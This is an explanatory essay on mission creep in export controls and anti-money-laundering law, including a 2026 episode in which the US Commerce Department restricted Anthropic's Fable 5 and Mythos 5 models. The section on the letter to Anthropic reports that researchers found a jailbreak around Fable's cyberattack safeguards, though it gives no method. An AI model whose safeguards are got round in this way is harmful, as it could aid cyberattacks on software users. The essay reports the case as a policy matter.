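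The military-intelligence rule of 2021 covers a narrow set of users, the intelligence services of foreign armed forces in countries that BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) lists by name, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, presumably because a spy agency can use nearly anything, whereas the older rule on Chinese military users applies only to certain products.

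The 2022 rule on advanced computing went further by making a civilian object a controlled end use. An exporter now needed a licence to supply many items for a supercomputer in China, whether or not anyone planned to design weapons on it. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ high-precision operations a second) within a certain volume. BIS justified the licence requirement by the value of such machines for military AI. A few weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal is broader than stopping weapons, although Sullivan would probably have replied that the two are inseparable in computing.

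BIS put the 2022 rule and two 2023 revisions into force before considering public comments. GAO's *Export Controls* gives the bureau's reasons, which included preventing buyers from stockpiling.

Congress has sometimes acted first. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed controls on a new class of "military-support" users, citing powers that Congress had added to ECRA in a defence bill. If BIS had finalised the rule under those powers, the expansion would have been authorised.

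### The European version

Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 works similarly but on narrower grounds. It covers unlisted items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported without permission. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, much as BIS does. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

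The regulation has no general clause about foreign policy, so adding a new ground for control usually requires new legislation. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a law to control surveillance technology that governments might use for repression. The Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2021 as Article 5 of the same regulation. The United States had already acted against Chinese surveillance companies in 2019 by adding them to the Entity List. Europeans had a better chance to object than Americans did, but their rule took nearly five years.

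Even under the European text, member states may control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. In 2023 the Netherlands used this power to restrict exports of advanced chip-making machines.

### Why a closed list invites evasion

The American chip rules show how quickly sellers and buyers adapt to a published limit. The 2022 rule controlled chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, the A800, whose connection was just slow enough to be exempt. This was legal, and BIS took a year to change the specification.

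Lists of names have the same weakness, because a listed company can buy through another one. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter over time. By this reasoning, a control has to keep widening to stay equally effective, and legislators who freeze a list to prevent mission creep would weaken the original mandate.

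BIS tried to deal with the problem in one step on 30 September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule, extends the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed parties. The rule counts their combined stakes, so it covers a firm if one listed company owns 30% and another owns 20%, an example given in National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

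The rule also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of A, A owns half of B and B owns half of C, all three are covered, although the listed company's economic share of C is only

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%.

With each further link in the ownership chain, the listed party's share halves again but the restriction stays the same. The rule does not automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats without owning half of it. The rule is therefore both broader and narrower than its purpose, a frequent drawback of tests that exporters can apply themselves.

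The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, following a trade agreement with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, matching an extension of the trade truce, and left the rule's text unchanged.

Trade diplomacy also held back additions to the Entity List. According to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), an interagency committee had approved the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing. The delay may have done harm, since one source told Reuters that companies in this group had supplied Russian drones that were later recovered in Poland.

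The list did not change from October 2025 until 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Megaspeed faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule on another gap, which had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

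So the reach of these controls depends heavily on what presidents want at the time. That counts against the idea that agencies always expand, but the mandate is still unstable, because a suspended rule can return without a new vote.

### The letter to Anthropic

The most striking use of a catch-all so far came in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use for cyberattacks. Both models are very good at finding software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

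According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Amazon's chief executive reportedly contacted the Treasury secretary. Officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, gives the wording. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to provide it to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

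The order reached people inside the United States because of the EAR's deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Releasing the technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore counted as an export to Canada, even if she worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company had seen turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

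David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a much more alarming account. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Outsiders could not determine who was right because the evidence was not public. Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

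The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" (about 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories) to use Mythos without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable lasted until 30 June, when he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. It also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

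Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, had sued on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion dropped the case after the withdrawal, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on the legal questions in the case.

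### Was there authority for it?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the "is informed" clause of the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in the countries of concern.

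The worldwide scope is hard to reconcile with a rule about particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of clause odd for this reason, and adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models served. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq (2026), saw a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but knew of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

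Commerce never published its reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it would have had to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous uses. That would resemble the government's argument for collecting everyone's telephone records. The argument is stronger here if a foreign agent can easily pose as an ordinary customer, and weaker if the safeguards mostly work.

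Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work and could be copied, stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind was not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

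Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. If that works well enough, access to a model transfers part of the technology itself. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet BIS does not treat it as a deemed export to give the running version to a foreign national in the United States. The comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

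It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which the rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown noted that the letter named no such item. Rozenshtein considered the weights the clearest case of controllable technology, and thought that some of a model's answers might also qualify, such as instructions for controlled equipment. He called the legal framework plausible on its face. An earlier rule controlled the weights of some advanced models, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

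### What widened

The decision fairly clearly meets the definition of mission creep, whether or not a court would have found it legal. A cabinet secretary made it in a private letter, and the public learned the full wording four days later from a leak. Its purpose, to keep a dangerous capability from foreign adversaries, was close to the original one, but a clause about the intelligence services of certain armies now applied to a commercial product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to.

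The government's powers also widened, though less visibly. Export law lets BIS grant or refuse licences. By the end of June the department had obtained a promise to cooperate on the release of future models, which no export statute required. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations at the White House's request, apparently without any letter. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in an afternoon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

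The controls lasted only 18 days, which is to the system's credit, but the law had little to do with it because the lawsuit had barely begun. They ended quickly because they were very expensive and very visible. Unlike most people harmed by needless controls, Anthropic's customers noticed at once. A bipartisan group of House members demanded to know the legal basis, and, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A letter about an obscure model with a few hundred users would have met much less resistance and might still be in force.

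Hoefer identifies a reason to expect more such orders. A government can choose to restrict only models that add materially to what adversaries can already do, or to restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The narrower approach requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do, which is hard to establish and changes monthly. The broader approach is easier to administer, so officials may gradually adopt it without deciding to. Hoefer takes the case for the broader approach seriously, because nobody can withdraw a capability once it has spread.

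Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating frontier models and of proportionate remedies. BIS does have one intermediate tool, a holding category on the control list with the code 0Y521, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it for the capabilities that worry it. An entry in this category is public, applies to every company, and expires after a limited time unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent place on the list. BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images.

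## Anti-money-laundering rules: one tool, a growing list of crimes

Export controls widened partly because buyers kept finding ways around fixed lists, but the list of crimes in anti-money-laundering law has grown simply because governments kept adding to it. They made most of these additions in public, so the list's history shows how far a narrow mandate can widen even when few officials exceed their authority.

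Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like honest income. The law counts it as laundering only if the original crime is on a list of "predicate offences". If drug dealing is the only crime on the list, a banker who knowingly hides a car thief's cash is not a launderer, though he may be guilty of something else. Adding car theft to the list makes him a launderer and gives every bank a reason to watch for car thieves.

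### How the system works

No government could follow every payment itself, so the law makes banks do most of the watching. The American version has four steps:

1. The bank finds out who its customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains.
2. The bank monitors the account for payments that don't fit what it knows. A florist who suddenly receives large transfers from a foreign shipping firm will probably set off an alert in the bank's software, and an employee will look into it.
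3. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, with some exemptions, even if nothing about them looks wrong.
4. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses them for investigators. The American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

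A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious. This stops criminals from moving their money before the authorities can act, but it also means that an innocent florist whose bank closes her account may never learn why, and so cannot correct the mistake.

### From drug money to virtual assets

Most countries' anti-money-laundering rules follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 set it up at its Paris summit in July 1989, mainly out of concern about drug money. The founding text was "a very short paragraph" of the summit's economic declaration, according to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal note on the FATF.

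In 1990 the task force issued forty recommendations. It asked countries to make it a crime to launder drug money and to consider extending the offence to other serious crimes. Further extensions followed:

| Year | What the task force added |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The proceeds of serious crime in general |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing |
| 2003 | Twenty named categories of predicate offence, from kidnapping to insider trading |
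| 2012 | Tax crimes as predicate offences, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2018–19 | Businesses that deal in virtual assets such as bitcoin |

The changes of 1996 and 2003 applied the same method to more crimes, but the change of 2001 gave it a different purpose. Money laundering disguises the proceeds of past crimes, while terrorist financing can involve small sums of legally obtained money meant for a future crime. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the plotters $400,000 to $500,000, and its staff found that the hijackers' banking had looked ordinary. The task force nevertheless took on terrorist financing at an emergency meeting seven weeks after the attacks. Governments wanted to act quickly, and the obvious tool was the network of banks that already reported to the authorities.

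The task force began as a temporary body that would lapse unless its members renewed it, which they did in 1994, 1999, 2004 and 2012. The 2004 renewal was for a record eight years, and BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) gives the expansion of the task force's remit to terrorist financing as part of the reason.

In April 2019 the members made the mandate open-ended. One reason, given in a speech to ministers that the FATF published, was that the body had already "evolved from a temporary forum" into a continuing commitment. In its official announcement, the FATF (2019) added that the threats were enduring. This is true of drug trafficking and terrorism, but it was also true in 1989, when the founders chose a fixed term.

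The 2019 mandate also lets the task force respond to "significant new and emerging threats" to the financial system, as Orrick's *FATF releases permanent mandate to combat money laundering and other proliferation financing* (2019) reports. This is in effect a catch-all clause. Ministers agreed to meet every two years from 2022, which gives them regular chances to object, but because the mandate is now permanent, they no longer have to decide whether the task force should continue to exist.

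### The American law behind the reports

The United States had started earlier, and with a broad purpose. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress let the Treasury demand records and reports that were highly useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory" investigations. The Act covered tax cases from the start, so using it for them is not mission creep, though it may look that way to someone who thinks the Act was originally about drug cartels.

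The $10,000 threshold for cash reports made the rules narrower in practice than their purpose. Congress left the amount to the Treasury, which set it by regulation in 1972. When banks and civil libertarians challenged the rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld them six to three, but the threshold mattered to two of the six. Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun joined the majority on the understanding that the reports covered only large cash transactions. Powell wrote that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions for him.

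Inflation has since produced such an extension without anyone voting for it. By the estimate in McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), $10,000 today is worth what about $1,200 was in 1970. The original threshold in today's money is therefore roughly

$10,000 × (10,000 ÷ 1,200) ≈ $83,000.

In 1970, $10,000 was more than most American families earned in a year, while today it is the price of a used car. The law now covers many people it once didn't, but this is not mission creep in the sense used here, because the figure hasn't changed.

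Congress and the Treasury had discussed raising the threshold but had not done so by autumn 2026. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act, which John Kennedy and eight other senators introduced in October 2025, would set it at $30,000. The House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (House Financial Services Committee, 2026) would set the same threshold and update it every five years. Even $30,000 is worth only about $3,600 in 1970 money. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told the House that he was considering higher thresholds and some credit for banks that have known their customers for a long time. The committee's chairman complained that a Treasury report on the subject was already five years late (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

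FinCEN has lowered the threshold in some areas. It can order extra reporting in a particular area for up to 180 days, after which the order expires automatically. Since early 2025 it has issued and repeatedly renewed such orders for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border. The latest, which took effect in September 2026, requires reports of cash transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*.

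Until 1986 American law had reporting duties but no general crime of money laundering. Congress created one that year, with a maximum sentence of twenty years and a list of predicate offences. It has added to the list ever since, often in laws about something else. For example, a 1996 law on health insurance added health-care fraud, and the Patriot Act of 2001 added bribery of foreign officials and computer crime. By common counts the list now covers more than 200 offences, though ordinary tax evasion was not on it when the task force's assessors examined the United States in 2016.

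FinCEN's role also widened. The Treasury created it by an internal order in 1990 to analyse financial data for investigators. In 1994 the department made it responsible for writing and enforcing the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act, and in 2001 Congress made it a permanent bureau by statute. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that banking supervisors consult it before taking significant action over a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* describes the proposal as part of a plan to lighten the burden on banks, but it would also give FinCEN more say over the other agencies that inspect them.

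The number of reports grew much faster than the bureau. Banks filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, the first year of the present system, about 163,000 in 2000, and about 567,000 in 2006. In fiscal year 2023 FinCEN received 4.6 million from all types of business, along with 20.8 million cash reports. The 2023 total is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, because casinos, brokers and money-transfer firms now have to report too, but the banks' own reports rose ninefold in the first ten years.

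### Why another crime costs so little to add

Suppose a legislature wants to act against illegal logging. Giving the job to an existing agency would be cheaper than founding a new one, but making illegal logging a predicate offence for money laundering would be even cheaper. It takes only a line in a bill, the banks already have the software, and the intelligence unit already has a database. Almost none of the extra cost appears in the government's budget.

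Banks and their customers bear the burden instead. GAO examined eleven American banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest. Customers face fees, delays and closed accounts.

Some invented numbers show why each new crime is expensive for them. Imagine a bank with a million customers, of whom 100 are handling money from illegal logging. Its software is very good. It flags 90% of the guilty and only 1% of the innocent:

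- guilty customers flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- innocent customers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. If the legislature then adds another rare crime with its own warning signs, it can say it has acted against both crimes, but the bank may get about 10,000 more false alerts along with 90 more correct ones, unless the two sets of warning signs flag the same people.

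An ordinary agency has some protection from mission creep because its staff can handle only so many tasks. Its director can ask for more money before accepting a new one, which makes legislators think about the cost. FinCEN doesn't employ the people who screen the payments, so it rarely makes such a request. The list of crimes can also grow without an ambitious official, because a minister, a campaign group or a group of victims usually pushes for each addition, and few voters will object to catching illegal loggers.

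Banks also have good reasons to report too much. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its American anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay about $3 billion. No bank has faced a comparable penalty for reporting innocent customers, and federal law protects banks from being sued over their reports. Banks therefore face the same kind of blame asymmetry as security agencies. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that, past some point, higher fines for missed cases make the system less informative, because banks report nearly everything and investigators can no longer tell from a report how worried the bank was.

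Expansion is harder when the people who would bear the cost are organised. FinCEN has postponed until 2028 a rule that would extend full reporting duties to investment advisers. In October 2026 it withdrew two proposals on virtual currencies, one from 2020 and one from 2023, that the industry had fought for years. A month later, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some foreign transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). All of these measures would put new duties on identifiable businesses, whereas the cost of a new predicate offence is spread over every bank customer in the country, and these customers have no lobby.

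### Does it catch criminals?

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) is the best-known attack on the system's results. Pol compared estimates of the world's criminal income with the money authorities recover. He concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recover from criminals.

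Both ratios rest on weak data, because estimates of criminal income vary enormously. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already concluded in a 2018 article, *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, that it largely could not. Recovered money is also a poor measure of deterrence. If the rules persuaded a corrupt official not to take a bribe, or forced a gang to give a third of its profits to a professional launderer, the recovery figures would not show it. Pol's numbers are good evidence that the system seldom takes money from criminals, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect on crime. Still, after thirty years and such large costs, it seems fair to expect its defenders to have better evidence that it works.

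In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, found that about 4% of its members' suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The figure excludes reports that investigators find later by searching the database, which may account for most of the value of reporting.

One FinCEN programme has identifiable beneficiaries. Since 2015 the Rapid Response Program has helped to stop stolen money in transit, mostly after online frauds. It has intercepted nearly $2 billion for 5,790 American people and businesses, an average of about $345,000 each, according to testimony summarised in National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*. These victims benefited from the widening of the system, because a network limited to drug money would have had no reason to help a firm that had wired its payroll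 to an impostor.

### Charities and Recommendation 8

The clearest harm came from the extension to terrorist financing. In October 2001 the task force issued a special recommendation, now Recommendation 8, describing non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. The concern was based on real cases, but the phrase covered a village school fund as much as a front for a militia, and banks took it as a warning about the whole sector.

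A charity that sends small sums to Syria or Somalia brings a bank little profit and some risk of a huge fine, so the bank often finds it easiest to refuse its business. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents non-profits, found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and about 6% had lost accounts. The survey relied on the charities' own reports and cannot show how many of the refusals were justified. A late transfer can leave a clinic without fuel for its generator, a harm the bank does not have to take into account.

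Some governments used the recommendation as a pretext. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior minister suspend civic association officers who were being prosecuted for terrorism, a charge that Turkish prosecutors have brought against many peaceful critics. Turkish ministers could say they were meeting international standards.

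The task force responded in 2016 by dropping the claim that charities are particularly vulnerable and telling governments to concentrate on the organisations actually at risk. In 2023 it revised the recommendation again to ask for measures that are proportionate to the risk and do not unduly disrupt legitimate charitable work. So an expansion can be partly corrected, but the first correction took nearly fifteen years, and a bank that closed its charity accounts in 2005 did not have to reopen them.

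### Were these extensions mission creep?

Defenders of the system can reasonably answer the charge of mission creep by pointing out that laundering works in much the same way whatever the crime, and that many launderers will take anyone's money. If only drug money counted, an accountant handling it could say he thought it came from cigarette smuggling, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. The task force suggested a wider offence as early as 1990. It published its later changes in its recommendations, and national legislatures passed laws to carry them out. Most of the growth in predicate offences was therefore authorised expansion.

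The defence is weaker for countries that had no say in the recommendations. The task force has about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It has no treaty behind it and its recommendations are not legally binding, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that fall short. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A parliament facing such a loss can have little real choice about passing the law, even if it debates it openly.

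Another problem is that small extensions add up. Legislators voted on drug money, then on fraud, terrorism and tax, and each proposal resembled the one before. They seldom had to vote on whether banks should screen all their customers for nearly every serious crime. This objection is weaker in the United States, because Congress gave the Bank Secrecy Act a broad purpose at the start. It is stronger for the task force, which began with a paragraph about laundering and now sets standards on weapons proliferation and the governance of charities. Its members approved every step, but a reader of the 1989 declaration could hardly have predicted how far its work would extend.

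### The reversal of 2025

The system has also shrunk, in one case very sharply. Criminals often hold money through shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns them. In January 2021 Congress overrode President Trump's veto of a defence bill that included the Corporate Transparency Act, which had support from both parties. The act required most companies in the United States to tell FinCEN who their true owners were. Congress had thus authorised FinCEN to extend its coverage from bank customers to nearly 33 million companies, most of them small and law-abiding.

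Business owners had until 1 January 2025 to file. Land Line's *BOI reporting*, written for truck drivers who own their vehicles, reports that a court blocked the law on 3 December 2024, an appeals court revived it on 23 December, and other judges of that appeals court blocked it again on 26 December. Another ruling restored it in February.

By then Trump was president again. In early March 2025 the comedian Terrence K. Williams begged Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting, to have the rule scrapped. Musk replied, "I can look into it." The next day the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, as CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports. It is unclear whether Musk caused the decision. Many Republicans had opposed the law for years, and the Treasury did not answer questions about his role.

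FinCEN issued an interim rule on 26 March 2025 that exempted American companies from reporting, and made it permanent in August 2026. It also promised to delete the information American owners had already reported. Its database held about 15 million filings from American companies. The states suing to overturn the rule estimate that it cut the number of companies that have to report from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000.

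Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The department argued that indiscriminate collection would give investigators little of value and that dropping the requirement would save businesses billions of dollars a year. Deleting the records also helps privacy, because nobody can later use them for a new purpose.

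Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. The Oregon attorney general's office, in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026), accused the administration of gutting the law. The Act lets the Treasury exempt groups of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful, but the states say Congress never meant this power to cover more than 99.9% of affected companies. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who had co-sponsored an earlier version of the law, objected that the rule undermined the law's clear intent.

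FinCEN took comments only after the interim rule was in force, though it answered them in the final rule. In *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (GAO, 2026), Congress's auditors found that the bureau had no valid ground for skipping the 60-day delay that normally precedes a major rule. FinCEN narrowed the mandate almost to nothing without a vote in Congress, which had widened it by an open vote. The tests of who decided and how openly also apply when a mandate shrinks, and this change does rather badly on both.

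A second lawsuit, by the chief prosecutors of two counties in Minnesota and Arizona, shows how quickly people find new uses for such a database. The prosecutors want the records for cases of wage theft and organised shoplifting as well as cartel money. They argue that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter, so the value lies in "collecting that information before the need for it arises". The government gave much the same reason for collecting everyone's telephone records. The argument is more acceptable here because company ownership is far less private than a list of calls, but it has no obvious limit.

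### Banks and immigration status

While it was cutting duties for companies, the administration gave the reporting system a new purpose. On 19 May 2026 Trump signed *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order about the risks he saw in banks serving people without legal status. He told the Treasury to warn banks about, among other things, payroll tax evasion, forced labour, and customers without verified legal status who open an account with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The government issues these numbers so that people who cannot get a Social Security number can pay taxes.

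FinCEN and four other agencies issued the warning on 5 June. A week later the Treasury made it easier for banks to share information about suspected customers through a programme Congress created after 11 September 2001. The grounds for sharing now include signs historically tied to immigration status, such as having an ITIN, according to *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

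Bessent said the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers", only to recognise suspicious patterns as they always had. He had a point about payroll taxes, since the Bank Secrecy Act has covered tax investigations from the beginning. The agencies reminded banks not to treat any one warning sign as proof. But paying taxes under an ITIN is lawful, and immigration status is not the proceeds of a crime. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the administration was trying to "get as close to the line as possible" without telling banks to enforce immigration law.

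The president ordered the change without a new law from Congress, and the agencies carried out the first part through guidance. This is the clearest case of mission creep in the history of the American system. It followed the easiest route described above, because the government could add a purpose to an existing network and leave the work to banks. Banks resisted with some success, and after months of lobbying they avoided a requirement to collect citizenship information from everyone.

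On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would expressly permit banks to ask about immigration status and permission to work where they think the risk justifies it. The rule would also stop company owners from using an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) to identify themselves. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advises banks to be careful even if the rule takes effect, because a later Congress or administration may ask why they collected the information and whether they gave it to immigration officers.

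## Agencies that stayed narrow, and the limits that held

People mostly study the agencies known for mission creep, so a history based on them has a selection bias that makes creep look more common than it is. Reporters, lobbyists and law firms all noticed when the Treasury gave bank monitoring a new purpose in 2026, but few people write about an agency that has kept to checking grain scales for eighty years.

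To find out how often narrow mandates widen, a researcher would have to list every agency that began with one, including forgotten ones, and follow each over time. Nobody seems to have done this. Political scientists have mostly counted how many agencies survive, which is easier.

### How long agencies last

Downs and many others assumed that government agencies rarely die. Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tested this on 175 organisations that existed inside the main federal departments in 1923, and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found nearly the opposite. Of the 426 American agencies in his data, all created since 1946, 251 had gone by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

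Much of the difference comes from how they counted. Kaufman compared two years half a century apart, so an agency founded in 1942 and closed in 1945 never entered his data. Such agencies are common, because the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work, *Political Learning from Rare Events* found (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004). Many of Kaufman's organisations had passed that age long before 1923. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity" (quoted in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010).

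Kaufman and Lewis also defined an agency's death differently. Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only if it and all its parts had disappeared, according to Glor's (2013) review of 33 such studies, *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the old work.

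Other counts vary just as widely. Only 16 of the 63 bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936 still existed in 2007, as Boin and colleagues report. In Germany, by a count that Glor cites, only 22 of 140 federal agencies disappeared between 1949 and 2006. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, put the average across recent studies at 54% of agencies, or about 1.5% a year. At a steady 1.5% a year, an agency's chance of lasting fifty years would be

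0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47, or slightly less than even.

A security regulator founded by statute probably has better odds than this. Kuipers and colleagues found that regulators and agencies with a firm basis in law tend to outlast others. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. The risk of an agency ending rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was founded.

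### Survival and expansion

None of these figures measures expansion. An agency can last a century without taking on anything new, or disappear while its powers pass to a successor with a wider mandate. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. It also abolished the National Biological Service that year, but most of the service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The second outcome is more common. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood examined 2,245 organisational changes made in the federal government between 1933 and 1982. By Glor's account, 14% were terminations and 49% were successions, in which another body took over.

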